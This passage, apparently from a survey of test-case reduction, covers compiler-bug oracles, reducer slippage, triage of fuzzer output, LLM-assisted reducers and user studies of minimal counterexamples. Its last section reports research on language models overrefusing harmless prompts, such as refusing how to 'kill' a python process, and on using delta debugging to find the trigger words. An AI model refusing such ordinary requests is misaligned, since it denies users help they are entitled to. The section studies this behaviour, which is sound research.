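C-Reduce constantly proposes invalid programs, so the researchers check each candidate, starting with the fastest checks. A candidate must compile without certain warnings, and it may also have to pass Valgrind, which watches a running program for memory errors, or Clang's analyser. Candidates that pass go to one or both of two slower tools. KCC runs the program according to a mathematical definition of C and stops if the definition gives no next step. Frama-C analyses programs without running them, but Csmith's programs take no outside input, so Frama-C can follow every step exactly and works much like KCC.

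To test whether the slow tools were necessary, Regehr and colleagues reduced the 41 wrong-code programs again with only the fast checks. Twelve of the results contained undefined behaviour. The researchers thought a compiler team would stop reading a person's reports before the twelfth bad one.

The two strict checkers did not always agree. Some disagreements came from time limits and some from bugs in the checkers, which the researchers fixed before the experiment. Others came from the tools' different aims, since Frama-C accepts some common extensions to C and KCC does not. A few arose because the C standard is unclear, for example about whether a program may set two small fields within one expression if they share a byte. The experts the researchers consulted could not always settle such questions.

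Someone who receives the report therefore relies partly on KCC or Frama-C to establish that the program is valid. Reduction makes this much less of a problem, because nobody could check 94 KB of random C for undefined behaviour by eye, but the maintainers who decide on the report are experienced C programmers and can check a dozen short lines.

Regehr later published a complete oracle for a wrong-code bug and explained it line by line. It accepts a candidate only if all of the following hold:

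1. Clang and GCC compile it without any of two dozen or so warnings, such as one about an uninitialized variable.
2. Both an ordinary GCC with optimization off and the suspect version, GCC 4.8.2 on a high setting, can compile it.
3. Both resulting programs finish within five seconds.
4. Their outputs differ.
5. Frama-C finds nothing wrong.

Frama-C runs last because it is usually the slowest. Compiler warnings are a weak filter, since compilers aren't guaranteed to warn about every mistake and the wording of a warning may change between versions. Frama-C does not check for all of C's undefined behaviours either. Regehr found that the reduced programs were valid in practice, though he said "there may be some luck involved."

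A compiler crash needs less checking, because a maintainer will usually fix it even if the program that caused it is invalid. The oracle can therefore drop the slow checks, which lets the reducer finish sooner and produce a smaller program. The program may not even need a `main` function, because nobody will run it. Regehr's crash oracle still rejects a few kinds of careless code, because they might annoy the developer who reads the report.

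### How a reducer ends up on another bug

Regehr likens using C-Reduce to asking a genie for a wish, because the result satisfies the oracle as written and may not be what the user had in mind. Slippage to another bug is a good example. Imagine a compiler with two bugs. Its optimizer crashes on any loop that divides by the variable in the loop's condition. Its parser, the part that reads the source text, crashes when the condition is missing, although it should report a syntax error. A fuzzer finds the first bug with a program that contains this loop:

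```
while (n) { s = s / n; }
```

The reducer tries deleting the `n` in the condition. What happens next depends on whether the oracle looks for any crash at all or for the optimizer's error message:

| Candidate | What the compiler does | Oracle: any crash | Oracle: the optimizer's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| `while () { s = s / n; }` | Crashes in the parser | Keeps it | Rejects it |
| `while ()` | Crashes in the parser | Keeps it and finishes | Rejects it |
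| `while (n) s / n;` | Crashes in the optimizer | Never gets this far | Keeps it and finishes |

The loose oracle gives the shorter result, 8 characters compared with 16. The maintainers can run it and see a real crash, and they will fix the parser. The optimizer bug is still there, but nobody is looking for it any more because the report it led to is closed.

The stricter oracle produces larger results because it rules out some small cases. When Zeller and Hildebrandt required the same crash point in FLEX, their result was about three times as long. A strict oracle can also reject candidates that trigger the right bug but produce a different message. For crashes, it is usually still worth using. Regehr's oracle searches GCC's output for the words `verify_ssa failed`, which come from one internal check. The match is less useful when the message is general, such as "segmentation fault," which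 many unrelated bugs produce.

A wrong-code bug produces no error message, so the oracle can only detect that two outputs differ, and they may differ because of another bug. Regehr and colleagues suggest fixing the bug that the reduced program triggers, then rerunning the original program. If the original still fails, there was a second bug. This check requires someone who can fix the compiler, so a person who can only report the bug cannot rule out a second one.

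In the slides for a talk, *Can you make it smaller?*, David MacIver, who created Hypothesis, lists slippage and invalid test cases as the two problems with oracles and says they are "secretly" the same thing. In both, the oracle accepts a failure that the user would have rejected. Hypothesis guards against slippage by requiring the same type of error from the same line of code. *Notes on Test-Case Reduction* (MacIver, 2019) explains that it also saves each successful step of a reduction. If the reduction slips to another bug and a programmer later fixes that bug, Hypothesis resumes from the last saved step that still fails.

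### How often does it happen?

In *Mitigating (and Exploiting) Test Reduction Slippage*, Holmes, Groce and Alipour measured how often tests slip, meaning that reduction changes which bugs they detect. They planted pairs of bugs in a short Python program that maintains a search tree, then reduced 7,500 failing tests. Because they had planted the bugs, they could check which ones each test detected before and after reduction. A little over 8% of the tests slipped in some way. For certain pairs the rate reached 83%, and one bug usually masked the other.

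Holmes and colleagues also reduced 113 tests that made Mozilla's JavaScript engine fail, and only three slipped to a different bug. An earlier study of the same engine had estimated 23%. They attribute the difference to the reducers, since theirs deleted lines while the earlier one also deleted characters and rewrote expressions. If they are right, the features that make a reducer like C-Reduce effective also make slippage more likely, because it tries many more programs and each one might trigger a different bug. Three cases are not much evidence, though.

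One remedy they tried is to remove parts of the original test that the first result had kept, then run ddmin again so that it can't return the same result. Another is to repeat ddmin with the deletions in random order. On tests of the search tree where reduction had lost a bug, the first method recovered it in 56% of cases on average and the second in 33%. The first took about seven times as long as a single reduction, and the second about ten times. On the three JavaScript tests, the first method recovered no bugs and the second recovered one.

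The random repeats also uncovered new bugs. The 113 original tests revealed 8 different bugs, and after ordinary reduction they revealed 7. Reducing each test ten times in random order revealed 10, because some of the reductions slipped to bugs that no original test had found. Regehr noticed the same effect while watching reducers run and called his post about it *Reducers are Fuzzers*. MacIver says he found what was probably a security hole in widely used software this way. A reducer that keeps every failure it finds loses fewer bugs when it slips, but it leaves people more cases to read.

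### Sorting thousands of failures

A fuzzer that runs overnight can produce thousands of failing programs, most of them caused by a few bugs. *Taming Compiler Fuzzers*, by Chen, Groce and colleagues, reports that compiler developers at several companies had stopped using Csmith, even though it was still finding bugs, because going through the results every morning was no longer worth the time.

Reduction may shrink different long programs to the same short one, leaving fewer to check. C-Reduce makes this more likely by changing names, numbers and types to standard choices wherever the failure still occurs afterward. Chen and colleagues reduced 2,501 programs that crashed GCC, and 1,797 of the results were exact copies of others, which left 704 to look at. Reduction produced hardly any duplicates for wrong-code bugs, where only 23 of 1,298 reduced programs were copies. These programs were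 about twice as long on average, 243 bytes against 128, so they could differ in more ways that didn't matter.

The researchers measured how much any two of the remaining cases differed in their text, the symbols they used, or which compiler functions ran. They then built a list in which each new entry was the case least like any already on it. A developer who reads from the top sees a variety of bugs early, and can push known bugs down the list by marking examples of them. Reading in this order was 32 times faster than reading in random order for finding GCC's crash bugs, and 2.6 times faster for finding its wrong-code bugs.

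Every case stays in the list, so the developer never has to rely on the tool to decide that two cases come from the same bug. Even discarding exact copies is risky. If a program originally triggered a rare bug but triggers a common one after reduction, its reduced form will match many others, and a tool that removes duplicates will discard the only evidence of the rare bug. Keeping the original programs until somebody has fixed the common bug requires only disk space.

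### Three ways to waste fewer tests

Fuzzers usually come with simple minimizers. AFL and libFuzzer can test almost any program, so their minimizers, such as AFL's `afl-tmin`, work on the input's bytes without relying on its format. This suits an image file or a network packet. When the input is program code, most candidate inputs cut a word in half or leave a bracket open, and the compiler rejects them before reaching the bug.

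*AutoDiDact* illustrates this with a compiler that crashes on any call to a function named `trace`, provided the code around it is correct C:

```
int count = 0; if (count > 100) { trace(count); }
```

A byte-level reducer ran 111 tests on these 49 characters, and 103 of the candidates did not compile. It finished with 36 characters and could not remove the `if`.

**Following the syntax tree.** A grammar lets the reducer parse the line into a tree. The declaration and the `if` are branches, and the call to `trace` is a smaller branch inside the `if`. *Hierarchical delta debugging* (HDD), which Ghassan Misherghi and Zhendong Su introduced in 2006, starts at the top of the tree, deletes whole branches where it can, then repeats this one level down on what is left. Perses, a reducer from 2018, also uses the grammar's rules to choose deletions and replacements that keep the syntax correct. On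 one 420-symbol program that crashed an old version of GCC, HDD left 19 symbols, Berkeley delta 256 and C-Reduce 20.

To show a wrong-code bug, a reduced program needs defined behaviour as well as correct syntax. The line `x = 2;` in the first example is a complete branch of the syntax tree, and deleting it leaves a grammatical program with undefined behaviour. HDD and Perses waste fewer tests than a byte-level reducer, but their users still need a tool like Frama-C in the oracle to detect undefined behaviour.

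**Shrinking the choices behind the test.** Csmith generates a program from a long series of random choices. If these are recorded, a reducer can change them and run Csmith again. Csmith only generates valid programs, so the new program doesn't need a validity check. Regehr and colleagues tried this in 2012 with a reducer called Seq-Reduce, which altered the recorded choices at random. Its results for wrong-code bugs averaged 14,462 bytes, twice the size of Berkeley delta's. Changing an early choice tends to alter everything generated after it, including the part that triggered the bug.

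Hypothesis, the Python testing library, relies on the same idea and has made it practical. MacIver and Donaldson (2020), in *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation*, give the example of a program that crashes on lopsided trees, in which the two sides of some branch differ in height by more than one. The generator makes one choice at a time, 1 for a branch with two further parts and 0 for a leaf. Hypothesis found a failing tree and shrank its choices in three steps:

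```
1101101100001101101001000
101101101001000
1011000
1010100
```

The first two steps replace a long run of choices with a few zeros, which turns a large part of the tree into a leaf. The last swaps two choices, because Hypothesis keeps the shorter of two sequences or, if they are equally long, the one that comes first in dictionary order. The final sequence describes a branch with a leaf on its left and, on its right, a branch that contains another branch. A reader can draw this tree in a few seconds and see that it is lopsided. The reducer only edited ones and zeros, ran the generator, and checked whether the program still crashed, so it needed no information about trees.

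Programmers who use Hypothesis therefore don't have to write a reducer for each new kind of data, and every reduced case is one that the generator could have produced. If the generator can produce invalid data, so can the reducer, but the programmer would have had to fix the generator anyway. Hypothesis also needs the choices that the generator made, so it can't reduce a failing file that a user sends in. MacIver and Donaldson say that its reducer can be a fair bit slower than those in similar libraries, with moderately better results.

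Hypothesis doesn't always reach the simplest case. MacIver (2020) discusses a test that put three whole numbers through several rounds of multiplication and failed if the result ended in 09. Different runs of Hypothesis reported (5, 6, 5), (0, 4, 0) and (−114, −114, −26354). Someone who saw only the first report might well wonder whether the two fives mattered.

Hypothesis has an option that deals with part of this problem. Once it has finished shrinking, it takes one part of the example at a time, holds the rest fixed, and generates new values for that part. If the test fails with all of them, Hypothesis adds a comment. For a test that divides `x` by `y`, the report looks like this:

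```
x=0,  # or any other generated value
y=0,
```

A 1-minimal case cannot show this, because the test needs some value for `x` and the reducer can never delete it. Without the comment, a reader might think the bug involves dividing zero by zero. If several parts have comments, Hypothesis also varies those parts together and reports whether the test always failed. Hypothesis makes only a limited number of tries, so it could have missed a value that makes the test pass, but a reader who doubts the comment can put in another number and run the test.

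**Inferring structure from the failure.** AutoDiDact, which Kumbhakern and Gopinath published in November 2026, has neither a grammar nor a generator. It infers the structure of the failing input by making small changes to it and checking whether the failure persists. In the example above, inserting a space between `trace` and the bracket preserves the crash, but inserting a space in the middle of `trace`, or an `@` in either place, stops it. From many such tests, AutoDiDact infers that spaces separate the units of this input, and where those units begin and end. It finds pairs of brackets in the same way. Doubling both brackets around `count` preserves the crash, while doubling only one does not.

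Once a reducer has this structure it can delete the `if` with its condition and then remove the two braces, which leaves 25 characters after 47 tests. Shortening `count` to `t` in both places takes 15 more tests and leaves `int t=0; trace(t);`. Learning the structure is not free. On an input this short, AutoDiDact spends 289 tests just to establish that spaces are separators, more than the byte-level reducer needed altogether. On large inputs the cost soon pays for itself, as with a program of 95 KB that crashes GCC:

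| Reducer | Format knowledge it starts with | Tests | Bytes left, without spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-level delta debugging | None | 232,803 | 45,061 |
| HDD | A grammar of C | 1,902 | 182 |
| C-Reduce, without its C-specific passes | C symbols and a list of bracket pairs | 8,174 | 132 |
| AutoDiDact | None | 3,023 | 151 |

On the 50 inputs with a grammar, AutoDiDact's results were about the same size as HDD's but took nearly four times as many tests. It found separators in all 74 text inputs but in only one of 51 binary files. On the other 50 binary files it fell back to deleting bytes, so it offers little to someone fuzzing an image decoder.

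AutoDiDact may learn the wrong bracket pairs, because it infers them from a few tests. In several C programs, it treated the `?` and `:` of a conditional expression as a pair of brackets. Such mistakes lead to extra tests or a longer result, but they can't produce a false failure case, because AutoDiDact keeps an edit only if the oracle has confirmed that the failure is still there.

### Edits proposed by a language model

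Language models can be useful in a reducer because they may produce simplifications that nobody has written a pass for. LPR, a reducer from 2024, alternates between running an ordinary reducer and applying rewrites from a language model. When the ordinary reducer can't shrink the program further, the model may find a change that lets it continue.

Nobody has to trust the model's judgement here, because the oracle checks each smaller program and rejects any that no longer has the bug. A program that the oracle accepts does fail, even if the model's reason for suggesting the change was wrong. A bad suggestion wastes one run and one model query. *AutoDiDact* raises a fair objection about the cost of these queries, since a fuzzer can produce thousands of inputs and the model would have to work on each one.

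A language model can instead write the reducer. In *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025) built ReduceFix, a system that does this for programming contests. They collected 200 wrong solutions to 20 problems from the contest site AtCoder, each with an input on which it failed. The typical input was about a megabyte. They gave the model the problem description and one example reducer for a different problem, and the model wrote a new reducer based on ddmin. Given one minute, 95% of these reducers shrank the input. They removed 89.1% of it on average, and reduced one input of more than 3 MB to three lines.

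Other language models used the reduced inputs to repair the solutions. Given ten attempts, they fixed up to 53.8% more programs with the short input than with the full one, so long inputs evidently give language models trouble too.

After the generated reducer finishes, ReduceFix runs both the wrong solution and a correct one on the shortened input and continues only if their answers differ. This catches reducers that lose the disagreement, but it has the same gap as the compiler oracle that only looked for disagreement. Contest problems have rules about the input, for instance that the first line gives the length of the list on the second. If a reducer deletes numbers from the list without updating the first line, the two solutions may disagree even though neither is at fault. The model is given the rules and may write a reducer that respects them, but the final comparison does not enforce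 them, so ReduceFix depends on the model to keep the input valid. A separate program that checks each shortened input against the rules, as Frama-C does for C programs, would remove this dependence.

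## Minimal counterexamples tested on students

Researchers usually rate a reducer by the size of its results and the time it takes. Keles and colleagues, for example, scored the reduced cases from three Haskell testing libraries by how far each was from the smallest failing case that an exhaustive search could find. The smallest case gets a perfect score, but it may still not help the person who has to fix the program much. *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*, by Danas, Nelson and colleagues, tested whether such cases help students in 2017, and the results were discouraging.

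The students used Alloy, a tool for checking a design before anyone builds it. The user writes a specification, which lists the parts of a system and the rules they obey, and then a claim about the system. Alloy searches all arrangements of the parts up to a chosen size for a counterexample, an arrangement that obeys the rules but breaks the claim. The internals of the search determine which counterexample Alloy finds first, so the first one may be cluttered with parts unrelated to the problem.

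One proposed improvement is to show only *minimal* counterexamples. A counterexample is minimal if no smaller subset of its facts is also a counterexample, an idea close to 1-minimality. The researchers compare showing these to filing a bug report with a minimal test case. They also tested *maximal* counterexamples, which contain as much as the size limit allows.

### A memory cell that refers to itself

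The task was about garbage collection, which means freeing the memory that a program can no longer reach. A reference-counting collector counts the references to each memory cell and frees the cell when its count reaches zero. It never frees a cell that is still in use, but it can miss some that are not. Suppose cell A refers to cell B, B refers back to A, and the program drops its references to both. Each cell still has a count of one, so the collector never frees them. The same happens with a ring of any length, including a single cell that refers to itself.

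The students were taking an upper-level course at Brown University called "Logic for Systems". In a lab session they wrote a reference-counting collector in Alloy, and teaching assistants checked it. They then looked at counterexamples to the claim that the collector frees every unreachable cell, and proposed a rule that would make the claim true, in effect by banning rings. The researchers gave them the first part of the rule and had this answer in mind:

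```
all s: State | all m: HeapCell | m not in m.^(s.references)
```

In words, no cell can be reached from itself by following references. The caret makes Alloy follow any number of references. Without it, Alloy follows only one, so the rule bans only cells that refer directly to themselves.

| Counterexample | Rule without the caret | Rule with the caret |
|---|---|---|
| A → A | Bans it | Bans it |
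| A → B → A | Allows it | Bans it |
| A → B → C → A | Allows it | Bans it |

A student who has seen only the self-loop in the top row cannot tell that the rule without the caret is too narrow. According to the researchers, the minimal output focused attention entirely on self-loops. Thirty-five students saw only minimal counterexamples and 25 saw only maximal ones, though all could go back to ordinary Alloy.

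| | Minimal | Maximal |
|---|---|---|
| Students at the start | 35 | 25 |
| Switched back to ordinary output | 28 | 10 |
| Kept going | 7 | 15 |
| Banned every ring (right) | 3 | 2 |
| Banned only self-loops | 3 | 5 |
| Proposed something else that was wrong | 1 | 8 |

The self-loop is a real counterexample, and a student can confirm by hand that the collector never frees the cell. It is misleading because it fits two descriptions equally well, that the cell refers to itself and that the cell belongs to a ring. A longer ring would fit only the second description, but reduction had removed the evidence that distinguishes them, just as it did when `[0, 0]` made a badly broken merge sort look like a routine that drops duplicates.

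A ring of two cells should also count as minimal by the researchers' definition, because it contains no self-loop and removing either reference breaks the ring. A student who banned self-loops and ran the check again would then get a longer ring as the next counterexample, and could correct the rule. The researchers do not report whether any student did this.

Although the first maximal counterexample contained rings of two and three cells, five of the 15 students who stayed with that format still banned only self-loops. The researchers suspect that the drawing was part of the reason. Its three self-loops were prominent, but Alloy drew the two-cell ring as one line with a small arrowhead at each end, and readers had to trace the three-cell ring from cell to cell. Later work on Alloy's diagrams supports the idea that drawing matters. In *Grounded Language Design for Lightweight Diagramming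 for Formal Methods* (2024), people who saw a diagram with pictorial elements answered 86.67% of questions about it correctly, compared with 73.33% for people who saw it without them.

Professionals might have made the same mistake. *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (2026) reports that working developers extend their understanding of a program "just barely enough" to fix the bug in front of them. A developer shown a self-loop could therefore stop after banning self-loops.

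### What seven students can show

Among the students who kept the format they were given, the minimal group did better, with three of seven right against two of 15 in the other group. This is weak evidence about minimal counterexamples, because a gap at least this large in the minimal group's favour would turn up about one time in six even if the format made no difference. Four-fifths of the minimal group also abandoned their format, so the seven who kept it may have been more patient than the rest, or quicker to find an answer. These successes make up 9% of everyone who started in the minimal group and 8% of everyone who started in the other.

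The paper gives no results for the 38 students who switched or for a group that used ordinary output from the start. So it cannot show whether minimal counterexamples lead to worse fixes than the arbitrary ones Alloy normally provides.

The switching itself is better evidence. Eighty percent of the minimal group gave up on the format, compared with 40% of the maximal group, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large between groups of this size. Many students said in the lab that the output frustrated them. However, the researchers attribute the uneven group sizes to differences in lab section size, which suggests that whole sections got the same format. If so, students who sat together may have copied each other's decision to switch.

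The study therefore gives good reason to think that these students disliked minimal counterexamples. It also shows how a minimal case can lead to a fix that is too narrow, but the study is too small to show how often this happens. The researchers wanted to test experts too, but got only two replies to the well over a hundred short surveys they handed out at a conference of specialists.

A tool could address the problem by finding an example that distinguishes two possible fixes. *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (2025) describes a prototype that does this for Alloy. Given several candidate repairs, it finds a minimal set of examples that some of the repairs allow and others rule out, then asks the user to mark each example as valid or invalid. For the two rules above, one two-cell ring would be enough, and deciding whether the system should allow that ring is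 easier than spotting a missing caret.

### When extra highlighting helps

The same students also tested two ways of showing which rules cause a problem. Their specification described a club that admitted only cats who were Kitty Bacon's connections, meaning his friends, their friends and so on. Under another rule, no cat could be its own friend. The students found that Kitty Bacon could never join his own club, and had to explain why and choose a fix.

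Alloy can highlight an *unsat core*, a set of rules that cannot all be true at once. For this problem, the core consisted of the ban on befriending oneself, the definition of connections, and the definition of the club. An extension called Amalgam highlights *provenance*, only what forces a particular fact in the one arrangement on the screen. It gave two explanations for Kitty Bacon's absence. Both left out the ban on befriending oneself, and one also left out the definition of connections.

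| Chosen fix | Saw the unsat core (28 students) | Saw provenance (35 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Admit Kitty Bacon along with his connections (right) | 22 (79%) | 23 (66%) |
| Count him as one of his own connections (wrong) | 0 | 6 (17%) |
| Let cats befriend themselves (wrong) | 1 (4%) | 0 |
| No change | 5 (18%) | 6 (17%) |

Kitty Bacon gets into the club if he is counted among his own connections, but this fix changes a definition that an earlier part of the lab depended on. Danas and colleagues had expected provenance to work better because it was more focused, so they were surprised that only students who saw provenance chose this fix. They suspect that the extra highlight on the friendship rule made the other students consider the whole specification and notice that the fix would conflict with it.

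The extra highlight also had a drawback, as half of the students who saw the core blamed the friendship rule in their written explanations, compared with a quarter of those who saw provenance. The students who saw the core named more suspects, but when allowed only one change, nearly all of them avoided the wrong ones.

If the two displays worked equally well, a split as uneven as zero and six would happen about three times in a hundred. That would be fairly strong evidence if the researchers had predicted it, but it was one of several comparisons, and they had expected the opposite. The difference in right answers, 79% against 66%, could easily be due to chance.

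The researchers then repeated the comparison with paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and provenance did better. They translated two simpler specifications into English and presented them as logic puzzles, one about an address book and one about a grade book. To train the workers, they added one rule at a time and asked which examples still obeyed all the rules so far. The invalid examples broke only the newest rule, so workers couldn't reject them at a glance. About 60% of the 320 workers passed. Those who passed then saw a situation that the rules forbade and had to pick the rule responsible.

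| Puzzle | Right after seeing the unsat core | Right after seeing provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Address book | 9 of 49 (18%) | 25 of 46 (54%) |
| Grade book | 23 of 53 (43%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. They don't necessarily contradict the students' result, because the tasks were different. Having fewer rules to choose from helps a worker who has to name the one responsible, but a student who has to change a specification without breaking anything else may need to see rules that are not at fault. Even the narrow display often failed, though. Provenance highlighted only one rule in the address book, and 46% of the workers who saw it chose a different one.

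### Examples that break one rule

Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, drew on research into how people learn concepts from examples to look for better output formats. Alloy normally shows one valid example at a time. They tested whether it helps to see several examples at once, and whether it helps to see examples that break the rules. The study was about understanding what a specification allows, not disproving a particular claim, but the researchers believe their argument also applies to counterexamples.

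They invented three sets of rules so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One described how imaginary creatures called blobs behave at a meal:

- exactly two blobs eat;
- a blob sings to at most one other blob;
- if a blob sings while eating, the blob it sings to must also be eating;
- blobs never sing in a circle.

A *near miss* breaks exactly one of these rules. Suppose that A and B are eating and A sings to C, who is not eating. This breaks only the third rule, so a reader who knows that the example is invalid has a good chance of finding out why. If Alloy searched for any invalid arrangement, the result might break several rules at once or be nonsense, such as a blob that is also food.

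The researchers recruited 848 people through the website Prolific and kept about 30 in each group after removing those who did not seem to be trying. Participants studied a set of diagrams, usually 12, without being told the rules, and then sorted eight new ones into valid and invalid. Anyone who made a mistake could study the diagrams again and retake the test. At the end, everyone tried to pick the four real rules from a list of eight.

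Showing three or six valid examples at once made no difference. Those groups averaged between 68% and 72% on the first sorting test, about the same as people who saw one at a time. Replacing four of the 12 valid examples with near misses, still shown singly, worked better:

| Rules | First test, valid examples only | First test, with near misses | Perfect scores, valid only | Perfect scores, with near misses |
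|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs singing at a meal | 69% | 77% | 1 | 8 |
| Blobs cooking a family dinner | 69% | 84% | 1 | 9 |
| A spaceship's route | 72% | 76% | 4 of 30 | 5 of 25 |

Only the improvement on the family dinner was statistically significant. The near misses also had little effect on the final test, in which people had to recognise the rules themselves. They seem to have helped people more with judging new cases than with stating the rule.

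Another group could press a button to turn each near miss into a similar valid example while everything else stayed in place on the screen. This group did worse than the ordinary group on the singing blobs, about the same on the family dinner, and best of all the groups on the spaceship, which had the largest diagrams. The researchers had added the button because they thought people were struggling to spot the differences in larger diagrams. The spaceship results fit that explanation, but the differences between groups on that task could have been due to chance. The people with the button also saw 16 examples instead of 12.

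To see how people used the near misses, the researchers asked students who had taken a course in Alloy to think aloud while they worked. Six gave usable recordings. The students typically guessed a rule from one kind of example and checked it against the other. One student with the button suspected that three people could not share a house, found a valid example in which three did, and then worked out that a teacher must live next to the school. The two students with the button were more successful and less frustrated than the others.

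Two other students saw two valid examples and one near miss side by side, without the button. They assumed that all three illustrated the same rule, but often they didn't. One student spent nearly an hour on the hardest set and made little progress. A tool that shows unrelated cases together can mislead people who reasonably expect them to be connected.

The researchers had kept the blobs in similar positions from one diagram to the next to make comparison easier, but 30 of the 224 participants in the singing study thought the positions were part of the rules. One wrote that the blobs at the bottom could not sing to those at the top. The family dinner rules were the singing rules with "is the parent of" in place of "sings to", yet the scores differed. Most people already know that nobody can be their own grandparent, so that rule was easier to guess.

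For the garbage collector, a useful pair might be the chain A → B → C, which reference counting can free cell by cell, and the ring A → B → C → A, which it cannot. The only difference is the reference from C to A. Neither study tested such a pair. Dyer and colleagues also knew the rules, as a person with a real bug would not, so they could make sure that each near miss broke exactly one of them.

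### Programmers with real bugs

A more direct test would give programmers a real bug to fix, some with the original failing input and others with a reduced one. *Facilitating debugging of web applications through recording reduction* (Hammoudi, Alakeel and colleagues, 2017) seems to be the closest study to this, but it cannot be used. The journal's editors retracted it after a University of Nebraska-Lincoln investigation found evidence of fabricated data.

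Some indirect evidence suggests that simple tests help. In *Do Automatically Generated Test Cases Make Debugging Easier?* (2015), Ceccato, Marchetto and colleagues ran three experiments in which 55 people debugged programs using handwritten or machine-generated tests. The machine-generated tests were as useful as the handwritten ones, even though they contained meaningless names. They were more useful on average to less experienced developers, which Ceccato's team attributes to the tests being simpler.

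*Fault localization* tools instead compare the lines of code that run in failing and passing tests, and rank the lines by how suspicious they look. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso tested one such tool on graduate students, who had half an hour for each of two bugs. One bug, in a version of Tetris, made the square block rise when the player rotated it. The other, in NanoXML, a program for reading structured text files, caused an error on a valid file. In the main experiment, 24 students used the tool for one bug and an ordinary debugger for the other.

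Students took an average of 12 minutes 42 seconds on Tetris with the tool and 14:14 without it. On NanoXML, they averaged 20:16 with the tool and 22:30 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Among the ten students who fixed both bugs, those with the tool were much faster on Tetris (8:51 compared with 14:28), but the researchers selected these ten based on their performance in the experiment, which weakens the comparison.

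The position of the faulty line in the ranking did not seem to matter. The researchers tested another ten students and, for five of them, moved the faulty line in Tetris down from 7th place to 35th and the one in NanoXML up from 83rd to 16th. If people worked through the list from the top, these five should have been slower on Tetris and faster on NanoXML. They were somewhat slower on both, but neither difference was significant. The logs from the main experiment show that people jumped around the list, looking for lines that fitted their guess about the cause.

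Of ten students who clicked on the faulty line, only one stopped using the tool there. The other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average. Parnin and Orso concluded that it is generally unrealistic to assume, as research on these tools often had, that a programmer will recognise a faulty line on sight. The students wanted to see the values the program was working with and why the tool suspected a line.

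The tool may also have helped students avoid fixing only the symptom of a bug. The Tetris bug came from a wrong setting for the number of ways the square block could be turned. Several students without the tool left the setting alone and changed the rotation code so that the block no longer rose, which is the same kind of mistake as banning only self-loops. None of the students who used the tool did this.

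*Causal Testing* (2018) describes a prototype that makes small changes to the input of a failing test, looks for up to three similar inputs that pass, and shows them alongside the failure with the differences in what the program did. For the sorting routine that drops duplicates, it might show the passing input `[0, 1]` next to the failing input `[0, 0]`. Thirty-seven people, nearly all students, each worked on six real bugs from a Java library, three with the prototype and three without.

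The students identified the cause correctly in 86% of attempts with the prototype and 80% without. The paper reports a p-value of 0.17 and reads it as an 83% probability that the two sets of results really differ. A p-value does not measure that probability, and a gap this size could well be due to chance. Nearly everyone who finished a repair got it right, with or without the prototype, and on five of the six bugs people took longer with it. They still liked the prototype, and 20 of the 37 rated the passing tests "very useful", the best rating for any part of the display. However, 18 marked one of the execution traces as not useful.

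When the prototype changes a test's input, it also keeps the original test's expected result. But a small change to the input can change the correct result, so a nearby test may pass when it should fail.

Recent studies report larger benefits from tools that use language models, but the studies are small. In *Time Travel* (2025), seven developers searched a project's history for the change that introduced a bug, once by hand and once with a language model's help on a different bug. They reported spending 45.6% less time with the model.

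Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, asked ten software developers and ten people in other jobs why an AI coding agent had failed. The developers were right 42% of the time from the raw record of the agent's work, 68% with an explanation from an ordinary chatbot, and 89% with a report from Joshi's system, which included a diagram and suggested fixes. Each person saw a different failure in each format, so some of the gap may come from differences in how hard the failures were. The developers' confidence also rose, from 3.2 to 6.1 out of 7. When Joshi checked the system, it had put six of 32 failures in the wrong category. The results do not show whether readers noticed when a report was wrong.

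## Refused prompts: finding the words that trigger a refusal

Language models sometimes refuse a harmless request because its wording resembles that of a harmful one. Researchers call this *overrefusal*. The user can see the refusal but not which part of the request caused it. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the refused prompt as a failure case and shrinks it with delta debugging.

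One of their examples is "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", which a model refused even though it is an ordinary question about stopping a program. Their tool, also called DDOR, reduces the question to the word "kill". When a second language model changes only that word in the original question, to "terminate", the first model gives a helpful answer.

### From eleven words to one

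DDOR first deletes whole sentences, which keeps the shortened prompts grammatical. It deletes single words only when one sentence is left, so if a refusal depends on two sentences, the shortened prompt keeps both in full. At both levels it follows ddmin, except that it doesn't test each part on its own, only what is left when one part is removed.

Zhou and colleagues give only the beginning and end of the "kill" example. If the model refuses every version that contains "kill" and answers every other, the algorithm needs six queries:

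| Words sent to the model | Reply | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| python process running in the background? | Answer | Try the other half |
| How do I kill a | Refusal | Keep these five words |
| I kill a | Refusal | Keep these three |
| kill a | Refusal | Keep these two |
| a | Answer | Try the other word |
| kill | Refusal | Stop |

Real reductions took slightly more queries. They averaged about 11 on XSTest, a set of handwritten harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and about 18 on a set from OR-Bench, whose prompts are longer and were written by a language model.

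### Who decides that a reply is a refusal?

Replies can be partial or hedged, so DDOR uses a small safety classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, to judge whether each one is a refusal. Zhou and colleagues checked the classifier on 400 replies collected during reductions, half of which it had labelled as refusals. Three safety experts labelled the same replies, and their majority label matched the classifier's on 394. In the other six cases, the classifier labelled the reply a refusal and most of the experts did not.

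That is a good result for a judge model, but all six errors are false reports of refusal. These do the most damage because DDOR deletes words whenever the judge reports a refusal, so a false report makes it continue from a prompt that the model had answered. The rate of these errors is 3% (six in 200). The reduction in the table relies on four reports of refusal, so at least one would be wrong about 11% of the time if errors were independent.

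The experts also judged only whether a reply was a refusal, not whether the refusal was a mistake. Another prompt in the paper asks how to create a misleading email for a security awareness training exercise. DDOR reduces it to "create misleading", dropping the words that made the request harmless. It reduces other prompts to "obtain drugs" or "explosive device", and a model that refuses those without context may be doing what its developers intended.

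Reducers for wrong-code compiler bugs have the same problem, because shortening a program can give it undefined behavior, so they check that every candidate is valid. DDOR has no such check during reduction. Its fragments are clues to a failure, but many are not failure cases themselves. A reducer that also required the shortened prompt to be harmless might have stopped at "kill python process", which is longer but which a model should still answer.

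### Does the fragment explain the refusal?

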